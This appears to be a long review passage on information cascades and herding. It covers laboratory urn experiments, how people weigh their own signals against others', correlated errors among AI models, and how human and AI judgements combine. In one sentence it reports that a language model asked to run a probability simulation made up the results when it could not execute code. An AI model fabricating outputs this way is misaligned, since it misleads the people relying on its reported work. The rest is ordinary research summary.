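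Once one urn leads by two guesses, rational subjects should ignore their own ball, as in the 70% model. Experimenters usually call this a cascade, but subjects often don't ignore their ball, so "predicted cascade" is more accurate. Among 45 of Anderson and Holt's sequences, 64% had a predicted cascade that held to the end, and 27% had one that broke. Subjects went against the majority more than a quarter of the time when their ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it.

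Subjects can all make the same guess without anyone ignoring a signal. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) asked subjects for their beliefs and added a version with continuous signals, which let them tell such herds from cascades, in which people do ignore their own signals.

### What happens in longer sequences

Six guesses leave little time for a predicted cascade to break. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) ran sequences of 20 and 40 guesses with students at Caltech and UCLA. The balls indicated the correct answer either 5/9 or 6/9 of the time, and subjects earned $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. The figures here come from Goeree and colleagues' 2004 working paper, which covers 322 sequences and 8,760 guesses. The table gives the share of sequences in which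 the first predicted cascade had formed and was still unbroken after a given number of guesses. Where two figures appear, the first is for the 20-guess sessions and the second for the 40-guess sessions.

| Guesses so far | Balls right 56% of the time | Balls right 67% of the time | Rational theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36%, 36% | 50%, 53% | 98–99% |
| 10 | 15%, 14% | 31%, 42% | 100% |
| 20 | 4%, 2% | 13%, 32% | 100% |
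| 40 | 0% | 13% | 100% |

The theory predicts one cascade per sequence, but subjects averaged three or more, and 7.5 in the 40-guess sequences with the less informative balls. Of the people who broke a predicted cascade, 84% had a ball that contradicted it, so a break was good evidence of a contrary ball. The next subject usually used this evidence, since more than 75% of the guesses right after a break matched the guesser's own ball. Rational subjects should respond this way if they take the break as a sign of a contrary ball.

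After most cascades broke, the same majority formed again. But a wrong cascade that broke was followed by a right one more than 21% of the time, while a right cascade that broke was followed by a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Right cascades also lasted longer. As a result, the last cascade in a sequence was right more often than the first.

### How much evidence it takes to follow others

Subjects may be right to break a predicted cascade if earlier subjects were careless, because careless guesses deserve less weight than the theory gives them. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, allowed for this by pooling 13 experiments and using subjects' behavior to estimate how often a person's signal was wrong in each situation. People should follow others once the odds that their own signal is wrong exceed 1 to 1, but the average subject did so only when the odds exceeded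 2 to 1.

In the classic case, the first two subjects guess the same urn and the third draws a ball that points to the other one. If each ball is right two thirds of the time and the first two subjects followed theirs, the odds are exactly 2 to 1 that the third subject's ball is wrong. At those odds the average subject would be undecided, although the theory gives a clear answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker reported that subjects earned 53% of the possible payoffs when following others was best, only slightly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

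In a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a smaller bias. Weizsäcker had used the balls that subjects happened to draw to estimate how accurate their signals were, although the experimenters had set that accuracy. In a situation that came up only a dozen times, a few lucky draws could make a sensible choice look like a mistake. To show the size of this effect, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who judged one another correctly and made few errors. These players chose correctly 88% of the time when they should have contradicted their signals, but Weizsäcker's method gave an estimate of 61%.

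With the true accuracies, and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, the results change as follows.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that own signal is wrong at which half of subjects follow others | 68% | 61% |
| Correct choices when following others is best | 44% | 60% |

On the corrected figures, subjects earned 87% of the maximum when they should have followed others and 93% when they should have followed their own signals. They could be wrong 40% of the time in the first case and still earn 87% because most mistakes lost them little money. On average, a mistake meant accepting roughly a 40% chance of being right when a 60% chance was available. Weizsäcker's main finding, that people follow others too rarely, still holds, but they lose much less money by it than the first estimates suggested.

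### Random error, overrating oneself and underrating others

At least three mistakes could produce this pattern. Subjects might choose carelessly, put too much weight on their own signals, or believe that others choose more carelessly than they do. Goeree and colleagues fitted models of all three to their data.

In the random-error model, called quantal response equilibrium, subjects make a mistake less often when it would cost them more. If a subject assigns probability r to state 1, the chance of guessing 1 is

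1 / (1 + exp(μ(1 − 2r)))

where μ measures how carefully people choose. At μ = 0 they guess at random, and as μ grows they approach perfect rationality. Everyone knows μ and allows for it when interpreting earlier guesses. Since going against the majority looks less costly to someone with a contrary ball, every guess depends at least slightly on the guesser's signal. No true cascade ever starts, and the public belief converges to the truth even though the signals are bounded.

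The next table shows how well each model fits the pooled data. A higher log-likelihood, meaning one closer to zero, is better.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Random error alone | −3650 |
| Random error, and subjects misjudge how careful others are | −3636 |
| Random error, and subjects overweight their own signals | −3466 |
| All of the above | −3462 |
| Random error, and subjects differ in sophistication | −3486 |
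| Random error, overweighting and differences in sophistication | −3411 |

Letting the model include subjects' overweighting of their own signal improves its fit far more than letting it include misjudgment of how careful others are. The best estimate is that subjects treat their own signal as if it were 2.46 signals, so they respond to a ball that should give odds of 2 to 1 as if it gave odds of 5.5 to 1. Once the model includes this overweighting, subjects' beliefs about how careful others are are close to correct.

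The evidence against underrating others is weaker than this suggests, though. People also underrate others in the model with different levels of sophistication, where some guess at random and the rest each believe that everyone else is less sophisticated than they are. This model fits nearly as well as one in which people overweight their own signals. When a model includes both effects, each improves the fit, and the weight on a person's own signal falls from 2.46 to 1.81.

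Researchers can't tell from a single guess whether someone overweights their own signal or underweights others' decisions. Someone who counts their own signal twice follows the majority in exactly the same cases as someone who halves the public log odds. The two explanations predict different patterns only across many guesses, and those patterns depend on the rest of the model.

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by De Filippis and co-authors (2022), which found that people overweight their own signals only when these conflict with what others did. If people thought their signals were better than they are, they should also overweight signals that agree with the majority. The finding fits better with reluctance to give up one's own view, or with distrust that arises only when others disagree.

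### Counting the same evidence twice

People can give each earlier decision too little weight and still overweight a crowd if they forget that its members copied one another. Suppose someone treats every earlier guess as worth a quarter of a signal. Two matching guesses then count as half a signal, so they go with the ball they drew when they should be ready to follow the others. Twenty matching guesses count as five signals against their own one, even if only the first two guesses revealed anything.

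A binary guess reveals little about how subjects weigh their sources, because it shows only which option they favor. Angrisani and co-authors (2021) instead let subjects choose from a continuous range, which shows how much weight they give to each source. In such answers, overconfidence should appear as too much weight on the subject's own signal, and neglect of redundancy as too much weight on the earliest signals.

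An experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) made redundancy easier to detect by having four people move at once. If each person announces log odds, the first four announcements contain one signal each. Each of the next four contains all four of those signals plus a new one, so the sum of the second group's announcements counts every early signal four times. A rational observer in the third group should therefore subtract the first group's announcements three times from that sum, in effect moving away from what those people chose. According to Agranov and colleagues, subjects rarely did anything like this, and on average they would have done much better by relying only on their own signals.

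The usual finding that people rely too little on others may partly reflect the usual experimental design. *Lone wolf or herd animal?* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) points out that in a standard sequence, following the majority is best at almost every position after the first few. People who always follow the majority therefore look rational, while those who always trust themselves are easy to spot.

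Their own experiment can detect both. Nine people each get a signal that is right 70% of the time and make a guess. The state may then change. Before guessing again, each person chooses either to get a fresh signal or to see the others' first guesses. If the state stays the same with probability 90%, the majority's first guess is still right 82% of the time, so seeing the others' guesses is better. If it stays the same with probability 60%, the majority's first guess is right only 58% of the time, so a fresh signal is better.

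A little over 63% of subjects chose the better source more than three quarters of the time. About 19% nearly always chose their own signal, and about 17% nearly always chose to see what others had done. An average weight like 2.46 could therefore come from a mixture of people with opposite habits. Duffy and colleagues are cautious about whether these habits are lasting preferences or simple errors. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments outside the student laboratory in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade sometimes followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals.

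### Subjects with unequal information

In the experiments by Goeree and colleagues and by Duffy and colleagues, everyone in a group had equally good signals. Nöth and Weber (2003) used two signal qualities, and Ziegelmeyer and co-authors (2010) tested how fragile cascades are in groups of differently informed people. Designs with unequal signals most closely resemble a panel of specialists and newcomers.

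The order of guesses should matter in such a group. If one subject's ball is right 67% of the time and another's 56%, the worse-informed subject should copy the better-informed one when guessing second, but both should follow their own balls when the worse-informed subject guesses first. If both count their own signal 2.46 times, the weaker ball has the effect of one that is right 63% of the time, so its owner still copies a better-informed predecessor. The stronger ball has the effect of one that is right 85% of the time. If the multiplier is the same for everyone, the bias therefore has its largest effect on well-informed people, making them less likely to join a herd.

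People may also be unsure how good the signals are, as in Chen's model of worst-case thinking. Sanchez (2017) found little sign of such thinking in an urn experiment for an undergraduate thesis at Columbia, *Ambiguity in Social Learning*. Subjects behaved much the same whether or not they knew how accurate the signals from the balls were, as theory predicts for symmetric signals. Another test, on doubts about other people's rationality, also found no support for worst-case thinking, even among subjects who disliked unknown odds in a separate task.

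### When others' choices add no information

Agranov and colleagues found that others' choices helped people who could already see the evidence behind them. If people were bad at learning from others' choices, seeing those choices should have been useless to them, or even harmful. The 606 subjects played a game of 20 rounds. In most versions, they played in groups of eight, and each subject drew a new ball every round that indicated the right answer 60% of the time. The main versions differed in what subjects saw besides their own balls.

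| Version | Others' balls | Others' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No information | No | No |
| Actions | No | Yes |
| Signals | Yes | No |
| All | Yes | Yes |

Rational players would do equally well in the last two versions, since the guesses add no information beyond the balls. By the final guess, someone who counted all 152 balls correctly would be right more than 99% of the time, compared with 81% for someone who counted only their own 19. Subjects, however, did better when they could also see the guesses. They relied on the guesses mainly when the balls were almost evenly split and the majority color was hard to determine. Subjects with high and low scores on a short IQ test relied on the guesses to a similar extent, and both groups benefited.

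One likely reason is that people make mistakes when adding up evidence, so others' guesses give them a check on their own calculations. The standard models leave out this benefit because they assume that everyone processes evidence perfectly or makes the same mistake. One weakness of the comparison is that the signals version ran entirely online, while half of the full-information sessions ran in a laboratory. However, the full-information results were very similar in the two settings.

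Subjects who saw others' guesses but not their balls also did significantly better than subjects who saw neither. Groups of eight did better than groups of four with full information, but not when subjects saw only others' guesses. In an earlier experiment with pairs, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) found no significant benefit from seeing a partner's guesses, so imitation may help only in groups of more than two.

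### Whether stubbornness helps later subjects

Subjects who overweight their own signals may help those who follow, as mildly condescending reviewers do. To see who gains and who loses, suppose each person draws a ball that indicates the correct answer two thirds of the time. Everyone counts their own signal 2.46 times, makes no other mistakes and knows that the others do the same. People then start copying when one answer leads by three guesses instead of two. The figures below give each person's chance of guessing correctly.

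| Place in line | Correct weight on own signal | Own signal counted 2.46 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| 6 | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| 8 | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 20 | 80.0% | 88.3% |

The bias makes the third and fifth people less likely to guess correctly, and everyone from the sixth onward more likely to. It lowers the expected number of correct guesses in a group of six, the size Anderson and Holt used, but raises that number in a group of ten or more.

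In Goeree and colleagues' long sequences, subjects who drew a misleading ball guessed correctly more often as the sequence went on, while those who drew a correct ball did about equally well throughout. With rational subjects, accuracy would stop improving after about six guesses. But wrong cascades break both when subjects overweight their own draws and when they make random errors, so overweighting can't explain all of the improvement. Nobody ran the same sequences with unbiased people for comparison. When four people moved at once, subjects neglected the redundancy in earlier decisions, which more than cancelled any benefit from what those decisions revealed.

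Forty guesses also provide little evidence about the infinite lines of people in the theorems. Goeree and colleagues could measure how often guesses were right, but they calculated the public belief from their own model. In that model the public belief converges to the truth, yet at the estimated μ of 4.23 even someone certain of the answer guesses wrong 1.4% of the time. Errors therefore never stop, and asymptotic learning fails in the strict sense. A model in which people slowly become more careful could fit 40 guesses about as well while predicting that errors eventually stop.

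The best amount of stubbornness also depends on the length of the line. *How fragile are information cascades?* considers a line in which each person ignores the others with some probability, and nobody knows who did. The error rate falls fastest in the long run if this probability is proportional to 1/n, where n is the person's place in line. For balls that are right two thirds of the time, the probability is about 35/n, so the first 35 people should all ignore one another. By the thousandth place, only about 3.5% should do so, and the error rate would be about 1.2%. Laboratory sequences end at about the point where copying should begin under this formula.

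Laboratory subjects get feedback that the agents in the theory of misspecified learning never use. In Goeree and colleagues' sessions, subjects played up to 30 sequences and were told the right answer after each one, so they could learn how far to trust one another's guesses. That may be why their estimated beliefs about other people's carefulness were nearly correct. Reviewers who rarely find out which manuscripts were sound have much less opportunity to correct such beliefs.

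## Human and AI judgements that share information

The theorems on learning assume that private signals are independent given the state, as when each subject in an urn experiment draws a separate ball. Two reviewers who ask the same AI model about a manuscript are more like subjects who have looked at the same ball. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of two AI models trained on much the same text. In these cases, adding up log odds counts some of the evidence more than once.

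### Counting one source twice

Suppose half of all manuscripts are sound. Two reviewers each form an initial judgement that is right 70% of the time, and both consult the same AI model, which is right 80% of the time. If all three judgements are positive, each reviewer combines their own with the AI's and reports odds of 7/3 × 4, or 9.3 to 1, that the manuscript is sound. An editor who treats the two reports as independent multiplies these odds and gets 87 to 1. The correct odds are 7/3 × 7/3 × 4, or about 22 to 1, because the AI's evidence, a factor of 4, should count only once. With k reviewers, the editor would count it k times.

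Counting the AI twice can reverse the conclusion. If the AI favors soundness but both reviewers' own readings go against soundness, each reviewer reports odds of 1.7 to 1 for soundness, and the editor arrives at 2.9 to 1. Counting the AI once gives 1.4 to 1 against.

Signals can also overlap only in part. Suppose k Gaussian signals have noise level σ², and the errors in any two of them have correlation r. The correct log odds of state 1, from an even prior, are

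Σ (Y_i − 1/2) / ( σ² (1 + (k − 1) r) )

Adding up the separate log odds from k signals with correlation r overstates the total by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. The k signals carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, which is never more than 1/r. At noise level 1 and a correlation of 0.1, an agent who saw infinitely many signals would still be wrong 5.7% of the time. Agents who see only decisions can't do better than that, so asymptotic learning fails for any fixed positive correlation, even though the signals are unbounded.

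Correlation is most harmful when errors are rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One alarm raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent alarms raise it to 83%.

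To see what overlap does to this figure, take the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for the chance that two judges with error rates p_1 and p_2 make the same error:

p_1 p_2 + r √( p_1 (1 − p_1) p_2 (1 − p_2) )

With a correlation of just 0.1, the doctor and the AI raise false alarms together about eleven times as often as they would if they were independent. When both raise an alarm, the chance of disease is then 32% instead of 83%.

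### How independent AI models are

Measured correlations between AI models are well above 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority label counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 2.6.

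The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli simulated models with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 91% of those. If their votes had been independent, they would almost never have been unanimously wrong. By the same measure, human annotators had 5.8 effective votes, so they had much more to gain from voting than the models did.

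Some of the correlation comes from sentences that are hard for everyone. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to this difficulty, or about 13% with a finer measure. An editor combining verdicts can ignore the cause, because a manuscript that confuses every reader also makes their errors correlated given the state. But the cause affects whether switching to other models would help.

Better models than Kohli's are now available, but they are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more than inaccurate ones. Models with the same developer or base model also agreed more. Even two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that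 both got wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These probably overstate how much information the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any evidence. The relevant correlation for the log odds is the one among questions with the same outcome.

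Editors who pick models from different families to avoid shared errors may gain little. Gorbett and co-authors tested 15 open-weight models on judging claims as true or false, using simple classifiers that read the verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

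The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 17.5% instead would do about as much. An editor who brings in a weaker model for diversity may therefore end up with more shared errors.

### One AI label that everyone sees

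Social media platforms sometimes label a news story with an AI prediction, which users see alongside earlier users' judgments. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a label to the binary herding model. This setting matches sequential binary choice exactly. A label that everyone sees has the same effect as a first verdict from an AI reviewer.

If the label is more accurate than readers' own signals, they all copy it, as they would copy an expert who went first. If the label is less accurate, readers start by using their own signals, but a herd forms more easily on the label's side. When the label is right, one right signal from the first reader is enough to start a correct herd, while it takes two wrong signals in a row to start a wrong one. The table gives the chance that the line of readers ends up right when their own signals are 70% accurate.

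| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readers trust the label more than their own signals | 100% | 0% |
| Readers trust the label less | 88.6% | 62.0% |

The label's accuracy affects these figures only by determining which row applies. It then determines how often each column does. A label that is right 60% of the time therefore gives a long-run accuracy of 78%, and one that is right 80% of the time gives 80%. Without any label, the line would reach 84.5% if indifferent readers follow their own signals. Only a label that is right more than 84.5% of the time improves the long run. (Lu and co-authors break ties differently, which makes the line without a label less accurate, so weak labels compare better in their simulations.)

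The label can still be worth having when the line of readers is short. A label that is 80% accurate raises the first reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%. It helps the first four readers but harms everyone after them.

The label also changes what an outsider should infer when readers agree. Suppose twenty readers call a story true after seeing the same label, which is right 85% of the time. An outsider who treats their judgements as independent computes odds of about 23 million to 1 that the story is true. The correct odds are 5.7 to 1, because the readers' judgements add no information beyond the label.

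Lu and co-authors compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, which had 480 sequences in which 11 participants judged in turn whether a news item was real. A third of the sequences had no AI label, a third showed the label before participants formed their own impression, and a third showed it after. The AI was right on 75% of the items, while participants' first impressions were right only 51.5% of the time, so a rational participant would always have followed the label.

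When participants saw the label after forming their own impression, they gave it on average about half the weight of that impression and about 3.5 times the weight of one earlier judgment. When the label was shown first, they gave it about as much weight as six earlier judgments. Participants differed widely. About 20% gave the label at least as much weight as their own impression, 46% gave it much less, and the rest were hard to classify.

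This looks like the overweighting of private signals in urn experiments, but here it could help the group only a little, because participants had hardly any private information to preserve. When the AI was wrong, the groups that saw its label did clearly worse than chance. These results come from a single experiment, and participants' impressions of the same story also seemed to be correlated.

As a remedy, Lu and co-authors suggest giving readers different AI predictions. They simulated 60 readers, some of whom trusted the AI too much and some too little. The group was right 85% of the time when everyone saw the same label, which was itself 85% accurate, and 99% of the time when each reader got a separate prediction of the same accuracy. But the simulation assumes that the predictions are independent, and Kohli's results suggest that a platform can't obtain close to 60 independent predictions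 from existing models. It would get some of the benefit, but probably only a small part.

### Advice that overlaps with what a person knows

A person can double-count evidence when consulting even a single AI. If a doctor and an AI system have both looked at the same X-ray, the AI's opinion is partly based on evidence the doctor has already used. Treating the two opinions as independent is called correlation neglect, and Amin and co-authors work out how much it reduces accuracy. Their setting is similar to the binary one, but the person estimates a quantity that can take any value, and the loss is the squared error.

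Call the inverse of a noise level its precision. Let τ_0 be the precision of the prior, τ_H that of the human's signal and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. A human who knows both precisions but ignores the overlap has an expected loss of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the loss if the signals really were independent, and the second is the extra loss from the overlap. Without the AI's advice, the human's loss is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H). If the human already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, the advice reduces this loss however weak the AI is. If the human already knows more than half, the advice reduces it only when τ_A is above (2λ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_H).

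The following figures are for an overlap of 60%, with the prior and the human's signal both at precision 1.

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human ignores the overlap | Human allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the human's judgement slightly worse, the middling AI and the human do better together than either does alone, and the strong AI does better without the human. In the last case the human still has information to add, as the final column shows, but double counting the shared information does more harm than the extra information does good. With these precisions, the pair can never do better than both of its members if the overlap is above 75%.

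Amin and co-authors show that if an AI improves by drawing more evidence at random from the same pool, such as text on the web, the overlap between its evidence and people's stays about the same. The overlap would change if the AI got access to new kinds of data, or if people started to look at different things. Amin and co-authors suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, since an AI that is less accurate overall could be more useful if its evidence is new to people.

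### Whether language models combine evidence correctly

An AI that combines the reports could in principle avoid the editor's mistake, but it would have to be able to apply Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether models can do this. In one task, a model has to identify which of eight fictional proteins it is dealing with. It is given the prior and the exact probability of every measurement, chooses up to six experiments, and updates its probabilities after each.

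Five models that answered without working through the problem first ended up giving the true protein, on average, over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian who ran the same number of experiments. When three of these models reasoned at length before answering, their probabilities were nearly exact. In a harder version, where the probabilities have no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

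So current models can do the calculation. But these tasks are designed so that the measurements are independent given the answer, and the model has this information. In the editor's example, a model that multiplies likelihoods perfectly will still get 87 to 1 unless it has information showing that both reviewers asked the same AI.

When people consult the same AI separately, one source can also look like two. Filbry and co-authors asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, and in most tests the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios. This happened far less often within a single conversation. Two reviewers might therefore get noticeably different answers from the same model, even though both answers rest on mostly the same evidence.

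Experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But the same work found that models adopt a wrong answer from elsewhere more readily when they already consider it plausible. Shared training data would tend to worsen this problem by making the same wrong answers plausible to every model in a group.

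### Herding among language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when thousands of AI agents see one another's choices. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people listened to unknown songs and could download them. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents had personas that differed in age, country and favorite genres.

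For each of 13 language models, the experimenters ran 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose without any information about others, which gave a baseline for each song's appeal. In each of the other 16, 720 agents chose one after another. Agents in eight of these worlds saw how many recommendations each song already had. In the remaining eight, the songs were also sorted by popularity. Since all worlds started with no recommendations, differences between them show how much early choices matter.

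Every model herded. When agents saw only counts, the shares of recommendations diverged from the baseline about nine times as much as in the human experiment, and when popular songs also came first, about four times as much, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions. Parallel worlds also came to favor different songs. This unpredictability was more than twice the human level for models without step-by-step reasoning. It was only a little above the human level for reasoning models, and three of them were slightly below it when popular songs came first.

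Human herds tended to correct themselves, with later downloads matching the songs' baseline appeal better than earlier ones did in 15 of the 16 human worlds. When people saw counts alone, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second. Among the AI agents, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change was about zero when popular songs were listed first. In that condition, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did.

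The comparison with humans is loose because people heard music while the agents read lyrics, and people could sample as many songs as they liked. Hashemi and co-authors say a matched human experiment is needed. More capable models herded less, so the newest ones may well do better than those tested, although less herding did not reliably lead to self-correction.

This experiment resembles sequential binary choice but doesn't match it. The experiment has no true state, so a herd can depart from the baseline but can't be wrong, and agents had no reason to care about accuracy. Popularity also affected which lyrics agents read, whereas reviewers in the basic model always see their own signal. The same reservation applies to *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), in which agents decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow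 have shared it.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) has a more closely matching design. A model playing a doctor is told one symptom, which points to the correct diagnosis, out of two, with probability 66.7%. It then sees the decisions of one to three colleagues and makes its own. In other versions, the private information is 55% or 70% accurate. The design tests how one model weighs others' decisions against its private information, which is only half of what a line of models needs to learn.

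Social learning also requires agents to make decisions that others can learn from. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had language models repeat an experiment in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. Uninformed consumers can treat the delay as a clue to what earlier consumers decided. None of the models reproduced all of the original human results. With some models, the earlier consumers' decisions did not carry the signal that later ones were supposed to read, so the later consumers could not have learned from them even with perfect reasoning.

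### An AI that learns from the beliefs it shapes

Unlike a label, which stays the same however readers respond, an AI model that trains on what people write can absorb beliefs that earlier versions helped to form. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this loop using a model quite different from sequential choice. Each person gets one signal about a quantity and then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. An AI forms its own weighted average of everyone's beliefs, and people include its output in theirs. Everyone ends up with the same belief, and the researchers examine how close it is to the plain average of the original signals.

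Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and people are five times as likely to have contact with a given member of their own group as with a given outsider. Ideally, the majority's signals would have two thirds of the influence on the final belief. Without an AI, they have 76%, because members of the larger group mostly hear one another. The table applies the model's equations to a fast AI, which keeps 10% of its previous output at each step, and a slow one, which keeps 95%. Both train on the two groups in proportion to their size.

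| Weight people give the AI | Majority's influence, fast AI | Majority's influence, slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in both groups | 71% | 68% |
| 5% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 80% | 70% |

The fast AI helps in the first case and does harm in the second. If the minority relies heavily on the AI, its members soon repeat what the AI learned mainly from the majority, and the AI then trains on those repetitions. The slow AI retains more of what people believed before it influenced them, so it helps in both cases.

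Acemoglu and co-authors prove that if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice of training weights improves learning across all the degrees of segregation and patterns of reliance they consider. If it updates more slowly, a range of weights does. However, slow updating does not offset the effect of bad training data. For example, if 85% of the training weight is on the majority and both groups give the AI 30% weight, the majority's influence is 80% with the fast AI and 84% with the slow one.

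Giving extra weight to the minority is also risky. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately segregated, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and also does harm if they hardly mix at all.

In the model, giving each topic its own AI improves learning on every topic, at any updating speed, if each AI trains only on the group with first-hand information about its topic and that group relies on it more than others do. Replacing these AIs with one general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. The benefit of separate AIs depends on knowing who has first-hand information. An editor can often tell which reviewers are statisticians, but on many questions the right group is unclear, and training on the wrong one would leave out the relevant evidence.

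## Human and AI in sequence: who should advise and who should decide

When a reviewer consults an AI system before deciding, the AI is the adviser and the human is the decider. The roles are reversed when people label examples for a system that makes the final decision. In Seo and colleagues' two-agent model, the decider assumes that the adviser has the same prior and noise level as its own. They apply the model to both arrangements. An engineer can set an AI's prior but not a person's, so the usefulness of the results depends on how close people's priors are to the ones that work best in the model.

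### How people distort probabilities

Seo and colleagues assume that people distort the true prior according to the Prelec function, which economists use to describe how people treat probabilities when they choose between gambles. A person who faces a probability p acts as if it were

w(p) = exp( −β (−log p)^α )

With α = β = 1, the function leaves every probability unchanged. An α below 1 raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, which makes a person open-minded in the sense used earlier. An α above 1 does the reverse and makes the person closed-minded. β determines which probability stays the same. If β is set so that 50% stays the same, an α of 0.65 turns 10% into 22% and 90% into 82%.

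Seo and colleagues fitted Prelec functions to the best priors for their two pairs of unequal agents. The figures below show how far the Bayes risk rises above its minimum at the worst value of the true prior.

| Priors | Adviser less noisy (0.8 and 1) | Decider less noisy (1 and 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.0039 | 0.0060 |
| Fitted Prelec function | 0.0009 | 0.0187 |

People who distort probabilities in just the right way would do better than people who know the true prior when the adviser is less noisy than the decider. When the decider is less noisy, the fitted function does about three times as badly as accurate priors. The best prior for an expert decider falls from about 0.74 when p0 is 0.3 to about 0.26 when p0 is 0.7, so a function that always rises with p cannot match it.

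The figure of 0.0187 makes the Prelec function look worse than it is, because Seo and colleagues chose the curves closest to the best priors, not the ones with the lowest risk. Accurate priors are themselves a Prelec function, with α = β = 1, so some member of the family loses no more than 0.0060.

The good fit in the other case is also less encouraging than it looks, because it requires a closed-minded decider. With equal noise levels and p0 = 0.3, the best priors are 0.38 for the adviser and 0.23 for the decider, which correspond to α values of about 0.60 and 1.36. Studies of gambles usually find an α below 1, so a typical person resembles the best adviser more than the best decider. A human decider with α = 0.65 would have a prior of 0.37. Paired with an AI adviser with a prior of 0.38, this person would err 22.3% of the time, slightly more than the 22.1% for two agents with accurate priors.

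These differences are tiny, and Seo and colleagues modelled people's behaviour but did not observe it. People may also treat a probability learned from experience differently from one printed next to a gamble.

### Whether the better-informed agent should decide

From these fits, Seo and colleagues conclude that an AI with less noise than the human is a good adviser. If the AI has more noise, they suggest that the human should advise and the AI should decide. They admit that this is counterintuitive, but quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the machine should have the last word.

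The case of a human expert with noise level 0.25 and an AI with noise level 1 tests the second suggestion. The decider's error rates for p0 = 0.3 and equal costs are below.

| | Human expert decides | Noisier AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decider projects, accurate priors | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Decider projects, best priors | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Decider knows the adviser's noise level, accurate priors | 12.6% | 13.3% |

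The expert should decide in every row. An AI that projects does worse than the expert alone (13.9%), whatever priors a designer gives the two. The suggestion makes sense only if we compare different rows. If the AI knows how good the human is and the human can't learn how good the AI is, the AI should decide, because 13.3% is better than 13.9%. The choice then depends on which agent can weigh the other's advice correctly.

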